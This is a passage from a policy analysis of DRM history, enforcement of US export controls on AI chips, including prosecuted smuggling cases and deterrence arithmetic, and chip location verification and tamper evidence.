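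HDCP failed more completely when someone anonymously published its master key in September 2010. Intel, which had developed the system, confirmed that the key was real. Anyone who has it can generate new device keys, so cancelling old ones no longer keeps a determined manufacturer out. Intel said that it and others could sue anyone who used the key to build a circumvention device. From then on, the older version of HDCP relied heavily on the law and on the difficulty of making and selling such hardware.

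The contracts remained in use after both leaks. AACS LA (2022), the Blu-ray licensing body, still supplies keys only to companies that accept its compliance and robustness rules. The 2024 HDCP licence also requires licensees to meet compliance and robustness rules and to accept possible revocation. A reputable television maker has little to gain from the leaked master key, because it can buy a licence and sell through ordinary shops without fear of an injunction.

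### Whether one leak supplies everyone

*The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, a 2002 paper by Biddle, England and two other Microsoft employees, gives the best-known argument that DRM cannot work. It uses "darknet" for all the networks through which people share copied files. It assumes that some customers will always manage to copy a popular work, that people will copy what interests them, and that fast connections link them. If so, most people can get an unprotected copy through the darknet without defeating the DRM themselves.

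A film is more likely to leak when more people buy it. If one buyer in 100,000 is able and willing to release a copy, and a million people buy the film, the chance that none of them releases it is about 0.005%, assuming they act independently. A control that stops 99.999% of customers can therefore still leave a free copy available to nearly everyone who wants one.

Legal action can make unauthorized copies harder to find. Biddle and colleagues observe that lawyers had shut down central music servers and then pursued Napster, a file-sharing service that kept a central index. Later networks had no such index, but a few users supplied most of the files and could be identified and sued. The researchers expected sharing among friends to survive any legal campaign, because outsiders could not easily see it.

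They accepted that even DRM with a widely known break could be highly effective if sharing networks were small and isolated, while the best DRM would fail if everyone could get every file instantly. Most real cases are somewhere between the two, so the main reply to the darknet argument is that a control can be worth having if it makes free copies late, inconvenient or unreliable. Studios earn money from a film in stages, starting with cinemas, so a copy that appears after six months does less damage than one on the first day.

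The Microsoft group also warned that DRM makes the legal product worse than the pirated one, because only the paying customer's song comes with restrictions. The group advised sellers to compete on price and convenience, and thought many would earn more without DRM.

### Evidence from sales

Computer games give the best evidence for the value of delay. Denuvo is a DRM system that publishers add to games, and hackers have defeated it after anything from a few days to many months. *Revenue effects of Denuvo digital rights management on PC video games* (Volckmann, 2024) used this variation to study 86 games released on the online shop Steam between 2014 and 2022. Publishers do not release weekly revenue, so Volckmann estimated it from public data such as reviews and player numbers.

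When Denuvo was cracked soon after a game's release, the game lost about 20% of its total revenue on average. If Denuvo lasted at least 12 weeks, piracy caused almost no loss, because most sales had already happened. A control that was certain to fail eventually could therefore still protect nearly all the revenue. But the study compares only games that launched with Denuvo, so its results don't measure how many customers decided against buying a game because of it.

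In music, by contrast, *Intellectual Property Strategy and the Long Tail* (Zhang 2018) found that removing DRM raised digital sales by 10%. It compared album sales before and after the four big record companies removed DRM from their downloads, which they did at different times. Sales of less popular albums rose by 30%, while sales of the most popular albums did not rise. Sharing may have helped people discover obscure music.

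These results are compatible, although the music result supports the darknet argument and the games result supports its critics. Most CDs had no DRM, so anyone could make an unprotected copy of a song on the day it came out, and DRM on downloads prevented very little copying. A new game protected by Denuvo usually had no unprotected version. DRM is therefore more likely to be profitable when it covers every source of a work during the weeks that matter most.

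Neither study measures the effect of law. Research on action against piracy sites comes closer, and its results are mixed:

| Action | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecutors shut Megaupload, 2012 | 12 countries with different levels of Megaupload use | Digital film revenue rose 6.5% to 8.5% for two studios |
| German authorities shut kino.to, 2011 | 20,000 internet users in Germany and three other countries | Users soon moved to other pirate sites, with little gain for legal ones |
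| British courts blocked The Pirate Bay, 2012 | People who had used the site more or less heavily | No increase in legal viewing |
| British courts blocked 53 sites, 2014 | People who had used the sites more or less heavily | Use of paid services rose 7% to 12% |

*Gone in 60 s* (Danaher and Smith, 2014) covers Megaupload, *Catch Me If You Can* (Aguiar, Claussen and Peukert, 2018) covers kino.to, and *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (Danaher, Hersh and colleagues, 2020) covers the British blocking orders. A likely explanation for the difference in Britain is that blocking one site left plenty of easy alternatives, while blocking 53 made piracy inconvenient. None of these actions depended on punishing individual viewers.

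Sweden tried to deter the viewers and listeners themselves. From April 2009, copyright owners could ask a court to reveal who was behind an internet address used for file sharing. Adermon and Liang (2014), in *Piracy and music sales*, estimated that internet traffic fell by 16% and music sales rose by 36% over the next six months. Almost all of the effect then disappeared, which the researchers attribute to weak enforcement. People seem to have been deterred by the higher chance of being caught until they saw that it was still low.

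Cheap, convenient legal services also reduce piracy, so a fall in piracy after a new law may not be due to the law. In December 2007 the American broadcaster NBC removed its programmes from Apple's iTunes shop. Danaher, Dhanasobhon and colleagues (2010), in *Converting Pirates Without Cannibalizing Purchasers*, found that piracy of those programmes then rose by 11.4% relative to piracy of other networks' programmes, although the law had not changed.

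The British studies partly address this problem by comparing people who had the same legal services available at the same time. Their results still depend on those services, because a frustrated pirate can become a paying customer only if someone sells what they want. The effect of the American ban on circumvention tools is even harder to measure, because the ban applied to the whole country at once and there is no obvious comparison group.

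### Lock-in, rivals and researchers

Critics object that DRM licences control much more than piracy. Princeton CITP was surprised by how much of the DVD rulebook concerned region codes, which stop a disc bought in one part of the world from playing in another. They protect prices in separate markets and do little against copying. A comment filed with the Copyright Office, *"Authority of the copyright owner" in 1201(a)*, objected that the licence let studios impose arbitrary conditions on manufacturers. For some time Linux had no licensed DVD player, which Johansen gave as his reason for writing DeCSS.

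*Legal and technical standards in digital rights management technology* (Burk, 2005) compares DRM to speed bumps, which enforce a limit without a police officer. Such controls can be cheaper than law, but a publisher can also use them to prevent things that copyright law permits. A DVD player blocks copying whatever the reason, whereas a court can consider why someone copied a short extract. The ban on circumvention tools makes it hard for an ordinary buyer to get around the block, even for a lawful purpose.

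Some companies used the Act against competitors whose products had little to do with piracy. The printer company Lexmark sued a maker of chips for refilled toner cartridges, and the garage-door opener company Chamberlain sued a rival that sold compatible remote controls. Appeals courts rejected both claims in 2004. Defenders of the law can reasonably say that judges corrected the worst abuses, but by then the chip maker had been under an injunction for more than a year.

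Researchers had similar trouble. In 2001 the recording industry warned the computer scientist Edward Felten and his colleagues that they might face legal action if they presented a paper on weaknesses in copy protection for music. They withdrew the paper but presented it later that year. That summer, the FBI arrested Dmitry Sklyarov, a Russian programmer, after he gave a talk in Las Vegas about the security of electronic books. Prosecutors dropped the charges in return for his testimony, and a jury acquitted his employer in 2002.

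The Act has exemptions for encryption research, security testing and making programs work together. However, an encryption researcher must first make a good-faith effort to get permission, and a court can consider how the results were published. Every three years the government can also grant temporary exemptions, which AI researchers have sought for tests of models' safeguards. The temporary exemptions allow the user to circumvent a control but do not legalise the sale of a tool for doing it. A law can weaken the control it is meant to support if it frightens researchers out of reporting flaws that others exploit anyway.

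### What carries over to AI

The contracts with device makers held up better than any other part of DRM. The makers numbered in the hundreds, few enough to list, and many had assets and reputations to lose and products that a court could take off the market. They also continued to need the licensor for new keys and for permission to sell the next model. Cloud companies and makers of AI servers are in much the same position. Someone who has downloaded an open-weight model is more like a person with a copy of DeCSS, because they need nothing further from the developer.

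The value of delay applies less easily to AI. Twelve weeks of protection were enough for a game publisher because most customers had paid by then. The danger from an AI capability does not fade as interest in a new game does, so delaying its spread by a few months helps only if defenders use the time, for example to repair the software it could attack.

Film studios could also withstand failures of copy protection. Each leaked film cost them some sales, but DVDs still made them a great deal of money after the encryption had failed. A similar system could be worth having against routine AI fraud even if it failed constantly, but not against misuse where one success is enough to cause a disaster.

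## Enforcing export controls on AI chips

The United States restricts exports of its most advanced AI chips to China, mainly to keep them out of military and intelligence projects. The chips have no built-in control that stops them from working there, so the government relies on paperwork, inspections and the threat of punishment. Technical controls therefore support legal deterrence much less here than they did with DVDs.

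### What the rules require

US export controls on AI chips are based on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes the rules and enforces them with the FBI and federal prosecutors. Exporters need a licence to send chips above certain performance thresholds to China and other countries under a US arms embargo. They also need one to supply companies headquartered in those countries, even if the chips go elsewhere.

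Because a sale inside the United States is not an export, Chinese firms operating there can buy the chips freely, according to *Exposure of Major Chinese-Linked Chip Smuggling Operations Shows Limits of Industry Self-Policing* (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute. The offence is shipping the chips abroad without permission.

The government has also changed which chips can be sold to China. In 2025 BIS restricted Nvidia's H20, which earlier rules had allowed. In January 2026 it began reviewing licence applications for the more powerful H200 case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them. Prosecutors can therefore charge someone with smuggling a chip that another seller might get a licence to export.

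Sellers have to find out who their customers are. A buyer normally signs an end-user statement, which names who will use the goods and where, but a seller cannot file it and ignore warning signs. Cadence Design Systems, which makes chip-design software, sold to a Chinese customer called Central South CAD Center. BIS said that Cadence had "reason to know" the name was an alias for a blacklisted military university, according to a law firm's review, Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). Cadence's lawyers spotted the connection and worked to drop the customer, but the company then exported to a related organisation. It admitted 61 violations, pleaded guilty, and faced penalties and forfeitures of $140 million.

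The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can also check what happened to goods after a sale. It completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in the fiscal year to September 2025, all but 54 of them after shipment, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. Officers at US embassies and consulates did about 88% of the checks. A congresswoman said in February 2026 that BIS had only 11 such officers, according to *US Warns of AI Chip Smuggling Fueling China's Military AI Ambitions* (2026). That would be nearly 150 checks per officer per year, across all controlled products and not only chips.

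The main blacklist is the Entity List. Exporters need a licence to supply the companies on it, and BIS can refuse. BIS added 143 names in 2025 and none in the first half of 2026. Listed companies can try to order through subsidiaries, so in September 2025 BIS extended the restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed parties. It suspended the change less than two months later, during trade talks with China, and moved the start date to November 2026.

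The maximum penalties depend on the type of case:

| Sanction | Maximum or effect |
|---|---|
| Civil fine | About $374,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater |
| Conviction under the Export Control Reform Act | 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine |
| Conviction for smuggling | 10 years in prison; for a company, a fine of up to twice its gross gain |
| Denial order | Loss of the right to take part in US exports |

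The maximum civil fine is proportionally larger for small sales. An illegal $50,000 sale could bring a fine of more than seven times its value, while the fine for a $50 million sale is capped at twice its value. BIS wants Congress to raise the fixed amount towards the $1.2 million available under the law on arms exports. It has also asked for ten years instead of five to bring a case, according to *AI Technology Export Enforcement* (2026), a briefing by the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal.

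### The Super Micro case

In March 2026, federal prosecutors in Manhattan brought what BIS calls the largest semiconductor smuggling case ever. They charged three people connected with Super Micro, a Californian company that builds servers around Nvidia chips. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw was a co-founder and board member, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a sales manager in the Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was a contractor. Prosecutors allege that from about October 2023 the group conspired to divert roughly $2.5 billion worth of servers to China without licences.

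On paper, the servers were for a company in Southeast Asia. Prosecutors say the group sent them there and then on to customers in China. This created a problem for those involved, because anyone who checked the supposed buyer's storage would expect to find the servers.

In December 2025 a Commerce Department officer went to inspect the servers. According to the indictment, the real machines had already gone to China, and Sun had helped set up dummy servers in their place and made false statements to the officer. *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (Patel, 2026) describes surveillance footage that allegedly shows Sun and another person using a hair dryer to remove serial-number stickers, which they then put on the dummies. Because stickers can be moved, reading a serial number from one doesn't confirm where the server is.

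It is unclear what first led investigators to the scheme. Attorney General Todd Blanche said in December 2026 that the investigation had lasted over a year, so the inspection may have been part of it rather than what started it.

Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 under a deal with prosecutors. The four counts were conspiracies to violate export controls, to smuggle goods out of the United States, to defraud the country and to obstruct justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). A judge will sentence Sun in September 2027. The plea settles Sun's guilt on those counts, but does not prove that Liaw or Chang took part or that every detail in the indictment is right.

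Liaw has pleaded not guilty. Patel reports that the court moved his trial from November 2026 to March 2027 after his lawyer disclosed that Super Micro had received a grand jury subpoena that might be relevant to the defence. Chang has not appeared in court.

On 8 December 2026 prosecutors unsealed a new indictment that added a fourth person, Shuwei "Sam" Shao, a Chinese citizen. They allege that Shao ordered servers through his own companies to hide that the servers were for customers in China and for Megaspeed, a large buyer of Nvidia chips. Some of the customers allegedly had ties to the Chinese military, according to the Justice Department's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026). The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026) reports that one of Shao's companies allegedly develops parts for Chinese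 missile and radar systems. Shao and Chang are fugitives, so half of the four people charged are currently beyond the court's reach.

Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro itself. *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August the company denied that any of its current top managers had known about the scheme and said it was cooperating with the investigation. The company dismissed Sun and cut ties with Liaw and Chang. About a week after the first indictment, investors sued the company, alleging that it had hidden illegal sales and weaknesses in its export compliance. For a listed company, the risk of such lawsuits may be as strong a reason to monitor its sales staff as the risk of a fine.

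### Other smuggling cases

Operation Gatekeeper, announced in December 2025, produced guilty pleas sooner. Alan Hao Hsu and his Texas company, Hao Global, admitted to smuggling and unlawful exports. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others used false shipping papers to export or try to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips. They received more than $50 million from China to help fund the scheme, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. The government seized over $50 million in chips and cash.

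Prosecutors made separate allegations against two other businessmen. Workers for Fanyue Gong allegedly replaced Nvidia labels with those of an invented brand, "SANDKYAN", and the paperwork described the chips as generic computer parts. Benlin Yuan allegedly organised inspections of the relabelled chips for a logistics company in Hong Kong and told the inspectors not to mention China.

In October 2026, FBI agents arrested Greg Lui, who owns a technology company near Los Angeles. The indictment alleges that he smuggled more than $300 million worth of servers to China. According to the Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026), he allegedly used false paperwork and shipped the servers through third countries.

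A case in Atlanta shows that checks by sellers can work. Prosecutors allege that in October 2023 three men tried to buy 750 servers for $170 million through a fake buyer in Thailand. An unnamed company's compliance controls stopped the purchase, and a later attempt to buy 500 servers also failed, according to *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026). When one of the men drafted a sales pitch, another allegedly replied, "DO NOT MENTION ANYTHING ABOUT CHINA," the kind of message that makes it hard for a defendant to claim an honest mistake.

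In a Florida case, by contrast, prosecutors said a sham property company got 400 Nvidia A100 chips to China through Thailand and Malaysia. Agents stopped two more shipments, one of ten supercomputers and one of 50 H200 chips. The government wants to confiscate the 50 chips.

### Whether the fine is large enough

In February 2026, Applied Materials, an American maker of chip-manufacturing equipment, agreed to pay about $252 million for sending $126 million worth of equipment to a blacklisted Chinese company through a South Korean subsidiary. The fine was twice the value of the goods, the highest the law allowed.

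Whether such a fine deters depends on the profit. Suppose a shipment is worth V and the seller keeps a fraction m of that as profit. The illegal sale earns mV, and the fine is 2V. If the chance of punishment is q, the sale pays when

mV > 2qV

The value cancels out, so the break-even probability is m/2, or half the seller's margin. A seller with a 10% margin will be deterred by a chance of punishment above 5%, but one with a 50% margin will be deterred only if the chance is above 25%.

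Delay further weakens the deterrent effect of a fine. Cadence committed its violations between 2015 and 2020 and settled in 2025. If a seller discounts future money at 10% a year, a fine that arrives seven years after the sale costs about half as much in present terms, which nearly doubles the break-even probability.

David Peters, who runs enforcement at BIS, told Congress in February 2026 that penalties could start at four times the value of the transaction. The table compares these cases:

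| Fine | Break-even at 10% margin | Break-even at 50% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Twice the value, paid at once | 5% | 25% |
| Twice the value, paid seven years later | about 10% | about 49% |
| Four times the value, paid at once | 2.5% | 12.5% |

Peters also complained that companies too often treat the agency's penalties "as a mere cost of doing business". Treating them that way could be reasonable for a company with high margins and a slow regulator.

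Applied Materials probably did not weigh the profit against the chance of a fine, though, because its compliance staff appear to have believed the sales were legal. BIS said that they had applied the wrong legal test, borrowed from import rules, and had therefore treated machines assembled in South Korea as foreign products. The company had moved the work there to avoid losing business after BIS blacklisted a customer. A large penalty can still help by making companies pay for better legal advice, especially when misreading the law would be profitable.

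Peters warned that heavier penalties should not discourage companies from reporting their own violations. The German manufacturer Bosch reported sales that reached Huawei, paid about $36 million, and avoided criminal charges. If reporting a violation halves the fine, it saves a company money only if the company thinks the chance of being discovered otherwise is above 50%. If BIS doubled both the full and the reduced fine, the threshold would still be 50%, so the discount matters more to this decision than the maximum fine.

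The formula fits smugglers less well than manufacturers. Greg Thomas, whose firm tracks grey-market chips, told Fortune that scarcity has made the trade almost irresistible: "The money is just too good." A front company may have no money left by the time it is fined, and its owner may be abroad. For people the authorities can arrest, the threat of prison matters far more than the fine.

Seizing the chips also costs smugglers money, even if they are never caught. Someone who resells chips at 50% above cost loses money on average once agents seize more than a third of the shipments. At a 10% markup, the threshold is about 9%. BIS reported 232 seizures and 705 detentions of goods in fiscal 2025, across all products.

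### How likely punishment is

Estimating the chance of punishment requires knowing how much smuggling there is, which is hard to measure because smugglers hide their sales. Known cases give only a minimum, since they exclude smuggling that was never detected. An analyst could also compare the number of chips delivered to a country with the capacity of its known data centres, but some of the chips unaccounted for may be in storage or in buildings that outsiders have not noticed.

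The Super Micro, Lui and Gatekeeper cases together involve about $3 billion, including goods that defendants only tried to export and allegations that no court has tested. The share of smuggling this represents depends entirely on the unknown total. The totals below are assumptions chosen to show the range, not estimates:

| Assumed value of all diverted chips | Share in the three cases | Share of the rest, leaving out Super Micro |
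|---|---|---|
| $6 billion | 49% | 13% |
| $12 billion | 25% | 5% |
| $30 billion | 10% | 2% |

The last column is probably a better guide for an ordinary smuggler, because the Super Micro case accounts for most of the money. If the total is $12 billion, the chance of facing charges outside that case would be about 5%. That is roughly the break-even probability for a seller with a 10% margin, and far below the break-even probability for a seller with a 50% margin. Even these figures overstate the chance of punishment, since a charge may not lead to one.

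BIS's own totals look more impressive. In fiscal 2025 it collected or helped to collect $278.8 million:

- $108.1 million in civil penalties, from 53 cases
- $84.0 million in criminal fines
- $81.5 million in forfeitures
- $5.3 million in restitution

Its investigations also led to 65 convictions and a combined 2,668 months in prison, or about three and a half years per conviction. Its funding was about $191 million, so it brought in more than it cost. The surplus is a poor measure of deterrence, because a law that everyone obeyed would bring in no money.

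The totals cover every kind of export, and some of the convictions had nothing to do with computing, such as those for sending guns to Mexico and one for filing false papers for stolen vehicles. Cadence's $95 million penalty makes up nearly nine-tenths of the civil penalties, and the other 52 cases averaged about $250,000 each.

As with copy protection, export control penalties are easiest to collect from established companies. Gerut puts penalties for sending semiconductor technology to China at nearly $420 million in the year to May 2026. Applied Materials and Cadence account for more than 90% of this, and neither case involved smuggled AI chips.

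Congress gave the agency an extra $44 million for fiscal 2026, and the administration has requested $450 million and 1,077 positions for fiscal 2027, which would double the export-control workforce. More staff could raise the chance that violators are punished, but not quickly. David Rybicki, a lawyer who handles such cases, expects that many current investigations will not produce charges for several years.

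The delay is one reason to interpret prosecution counts carefully. Indictments from BIS investigations rose from 112 in 2024 to 162 in 2025. The increase could reflect more smuggling, more investigators or the end of some long investigations. Defendants may also be unusually careless or unusually large operators, so their methods may not be typical. Nobody can count the people who considered smuggling and decided against it.

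Random inspections would give better evidence of the overall leak rate. If inspectors chose 300 exported servers at random and found all of them in place, they could be about 95% confident that less than 1% of all exported servers were missing. They would need to test the machines as well as read the labels, or dummy servers would pass. BIS says its checks help it follow transactions to their conclusion, but checks that target suspicious buyers cannot measure the overall leak rate.

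### Whether the controls are worth enforcing

Supporters of the controls can cite the smuggling as evidence that the controls limit supply, since Chinese buyers would have little reason to use front companies and pay a premium if they could get enough chips legally. FDD argues that China is still behind in AI and is willing to pay heavily to catch up. Nvidia says that it provides no service or support for diverted systems and that this makes smuggling "a recipe for failure" as systems become larger and more complex. A smuggled chip may therefore be worth less to its owner than a legal one, even if it works.

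Some leakage is also tolerable here. One diverted server does little damage, because training a leading model takes thousands of chips in one place. At the price in the Atlanta order, $2.5 billion would buy about 11,000 servers, or around 88,000 chips if each held the usual eight. Newer servers cost more, so the real number is probably lower. A leak of this size could supply a large training run, but China would still have fewer chips than it would in an open market.

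Other critics accept the aim but think the government is not serious about it. In *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, Scissors and Wong (2026) argue that Washington has knowingly protected loopholes that China exploits. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, found a significant gap between the written controls and their enforcement by government and companies. It warned that China is using smuggled American components to develop AI for its military. FDD supports the controls but treats the Super Micro case as a failure of industry self-policing.

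Nvidia used to dismiss claims of chip smuggling as "tall tales" and said that there was no evidence of diversion. In May 2026 it said instead that its own checks had led to prosecutions of would-be smugglers and that enforcement was "rigorous and effective". These statements are hard to reconcile, since successful prosecutions are evidence that people were trying to divert chips. Peters answered "Simply put, yes" when Congress asked whether smuggling was happening.

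A different objection is that the controls speed up Chinese chipmaking. If Chinese companies cannot buy from Nvidia, domestic chipmakers gain customers they might not otherwise have won, and the Chinese government has a stronger reason to subsidise them. The controls could then harm the United States more in the long run than they help it in the short run. Smuggling weakens this effect, because a company that can get Nvidia chips on the black market has less need for a Chinese substitute, so better enforcement would strengthen the effect.

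How much weight this deserves depends on what China would do without the controls. The Chinese government also decides whether to allow imports of the H200 chips that the United States is willing to license, and its ministries were still working out their conditions in early 2026, according to Alvarez & Marsal. This suggests that China wants a domestic chip industry even when American chips are available. It would probably want one without the controls too, though they may speed up the industry's development.

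Cooperation from other countries also matters. The 2018 Act notes that export controls on widely available goods are generally less effective when only one country imposes them. Leading AI chips come from few suppliers, so they are easier to control than the cheap components found in Russian missiles. But BIS reports disagreements with allies over chipmaking equipment, which a Chinese chipmaker would need to replace Nvidia's chips.

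Congress became more impatient in November 2026, when Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used powers under the 2018 Act to publish information about applications for licences to export Nvidia and AMD chips to China (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License*, 2026). Many Republicans have joined Democrats in promising tighter controls, according to Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls* (2026). Lawmakers were also negotiating whether the annual defence bill should include the Chip Security Act, which would require ways to verify whether chips had been diverted (Rehman, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, 2026).

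### The November 2026 rule

That month BIS issued a rule to close two routes around the controls: data centres outside China that serve Chinese companies, and countries through which smugglers are thought likely to send chips. The rule took effect on 19 November.

The data-centre part prevents Chinese companies from remotely renting chips that they could not import. Exporters now need a licence if they know that chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will provide a significant amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another embargoed country. BIS will consider applications case by case. There is an exception for commercial recommender systems, such as software that suggests products to an online shop's customers.

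The duty continues after the sale, so if a data centre later starts supplying large amounts of computing power to such a company, its owner or operator must get a licence. Data centres that were already doing so have 90 days from the rule's effective date, until mid-February 2027, to get one or face future export restrictions, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

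Cutting off a company's future chip supplies is a sanction similar to revoking a DVD licence. A data centre is large and has a known address, and its owner will want newer chips in a few years, so the threat can influence a foreign company that an American court might struggle to punish. It will work less well on an operator that plans to make its money quickly and close.

The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher than normal risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements. In the rule, BIS warns that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or tighter export controls of their own.

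A licence application gives BIS a chance to examine the buyer before the chips leave, when refusing a licence takes much less effort than a prosecution. In the Super Micro case, a Commerce officer allegedly arrived after the servers had gone. However, someone willing to forge an end-user statement can also lie on an application. BIS already handles about 30,500 applications a year, and in 2025 it took an average of 62 days to process each one. More applications without more staff could mean longer delays for honest buyers or less careful reviews.

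The Megaspeed case shows how much may depend on these reviews. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Megaspeed made deals with Nvidia worth $12 billion and that some of the chips may have gone to China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, stepped down a few days before the rule, after reports about, among other things, his relationship with a Megaspeed executive.

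The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued its remote access rule as an interim final rule, so it took effect immediately. BIS is taking public comments until mid-January 2027, and the government could still change the rule. Unusually, BIS said in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule.

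### Paying people to report smuggling

The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would try to raise the chance of detection by paying informants. The Senate passed it without objection on 20 May 2026, a month after a House committee approved a matching bill, according to NTD's *Senate Passes Legislation to Create Whistleblower Program to Stop Smuggling* (2026). No vote by the full House had been reported by early December.

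Under the bill, a person whose original information led to a fine would receive 10% to 30% of the money collected. BIS would have to set up a secure website for reports and start investigating credible ones within 60 days. Employers could not fire or otherwise punish workers for reporting, and the government would keep informants' names confidential. Fines from export cases would pay for the scheme.

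Large-scale smuggling needs many people, including sales staff, brokers, warehouse workers and shippers. If ten of them know enough to report a scheme, and each independently has a 5% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one reports it is about 40%. If the prospect of a reward doubled each person's chance to 10%, the chance of at least one report would rise to about 65%. An extra end-use check abroad is unlikely to add as much, particularly if the smugglers have prepared the warehouse for it.

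The bill would reward informants most when the violator can pay a large fine. For a fine like the one Applied Materials paid, an informant could receive between $25 million and $76 million. A front company that has already sent its money abroad might pay no fine, and the informant would get nothing. Employees of a server manufacturer would therefore have a much stronger reason to come forward than packers in a smuggler's warehouse.

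## Location checks and tamper evidence on chips

The dummy servers in the Super Micro case allegedly carried serial-number stickers from the real ones. A chip that could prove its identity and position would have been much harder to fake. Location verification means checking where a chip is by inspection, attestation (a signed report that a device makes about itself) or timed network signals. These methods only produce evidence of a chip's location and don't stop anyone from moving it.

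### Timing a chip's reply

The cheapest method works because no signal travels faster than light. A trusted server in a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back, and the server checks the signature and times the exchange. Because the number is random, nobody can prepare the answer in advance. The signature shows that the reply came from that chip or from someone who has its key.

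If the round trip takes time t and light travels at speed c, the chip's distance d from the server is limited by

d ≤ ct / 2

Light covers about 300 km in a millisecond. If a server sends a signal to a chip and receives the reply 10 milliseconds later, the signal has travelled at most 3,000 km, so the chip is within 1,500 km of the server. Light in optical fibre moves at about two-thirds of this speed, which lowers the limit to 1,000 km. If network equipment and the chip itself account for 2 of the 10 milliseconds, the limit is 800 km. The server's operator can rely on these lower limits only if it is sure about the delays. A chip connected by a faster route, such as a microwave link, could be more than 800 km away, but never more than 1,500 km.

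Signals can't travel faster than light, so a chip that replies to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds can't be in mainland China, which is more than 2,000 km away. A server in Hanoi would need a reply in less than a millisecond to rule out China, because the border is under 150 km away. Extra delay can only make a chip look more distant, so an owner can't make a chip in Shanghai seem close to Singapore by slowing its reply. With several servers, each reply places the chip within a circle around that server, and the chip must be where the circles overlap.

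Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimates that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). *The Chip Security Act*, from the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports mandatory checks, gives about 50 miles. Twenty miles of fibre adds only about a third of a millisecond to a round trip, so small uncertainties about the network greatly affect the location estimate. Either level of accuracy is enough to distinguish Singapore from Shanghai, but perhaps not a data centre in Singapore from one just across the strait in Malaysia.

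Even a perfect check would show only that the chip was in the area when it replied. It wouldn't show who was using the chip, so a Chinese company could rent one in a permitted location over the internet. Well-resourced adversaries might also make a chip appear to be somewhere it is not, for example by extracting its key and installing the key in a machine near the server.

A regulator also can't tell from the distance figures how often the check would fail a chip that hasn't been diverted or pass one that has. Suppose a regulator checks 100,000 chips, of which 1,000 have been diverted to China. If the check catches 95% of the diverted chips and wrongly fails 1% of the others, it will raise 950 correct alarms and 990 false ones. Repeating the check would clear nearly all the false alarms if brief network congestion had caused them, but it would not help with a data centre whose connection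 is always slow, and someone would have to visit.

### Nvidia's tracking tool

Nvidia already has a tool for checking chip location, Fleet Intelligence, which it announced in December 2025. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the tool assesses location from server data and signal delay. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require the tool for neoclouds (companies whose main business is renting out AI chips) outside the United States. Customers will use it to verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits.

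Nvidia says the tool covers more than 100,000 chips. That is fewer than the 140,000 that smugglers took to China in 2024 alone, according to an estimate cited by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. Voltgrid News reports that, according to Nvidia, only the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations support the signed reports, which would exclude the H100s and H200s in the Gatekeeper case. The Action Fund says that working prototypes already exist on H100s. Both claims could be true if Nvidia means supported products and the Action Fund means experiments.

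Nvidia has made the tool a condition of purchase, so a company that refuses it would presumably lose access to future chips. As with the November export rule, that threat means little to a company that doesn't plan to stay in business. However, if Nvidia compared its sales records with the chips that report, it could at least see which ones had never done so. Nvidia has not given a start date or explained what will happen to cloud companies that decline the tool.

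### Tamper evidence and inspection

A location check is only as reliable as the chip that responds to it. Engineers can protect the chip with tamper resistance, which is meant to keep the owner from altering it, or settle for tamper evidence, which is meant to make alterations detectable.

Tamper resistance is hard to achieve. Ansari compares two designs for a secure on-chip meter. One spreads about 10,000 tiny security blocks over the chip, which would take up less than 1% of an H100. An attacker would have to defeat many blocks, but no single barrier protects them. The other design puts one guard processor in a sealed enclosure. This is easier to protect, but an attacker who gets through the enclosure defeats the whole system. Published research has also not settled how much the guard would slow the chip down. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara,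 Kulp and colleagues, 2025), which draws on a workshop of hardware, AI and policy researchers, also concludes that protection against well-resourced attackers needs further research.

Tamper evidence can meet a lower standard because an inspector can look for chips that have been opened. Suppose a data centre has 1,000 chips and its owner has opened 50 of them to disable the location check. An inspector who examines 60 chips at random has about a 96% chance of finding at least one that has been opened, provided the damage is always visible. The seal doesn't need to survive a laboratory attack, as long as it is very hard to open and close again without leaving a mark.

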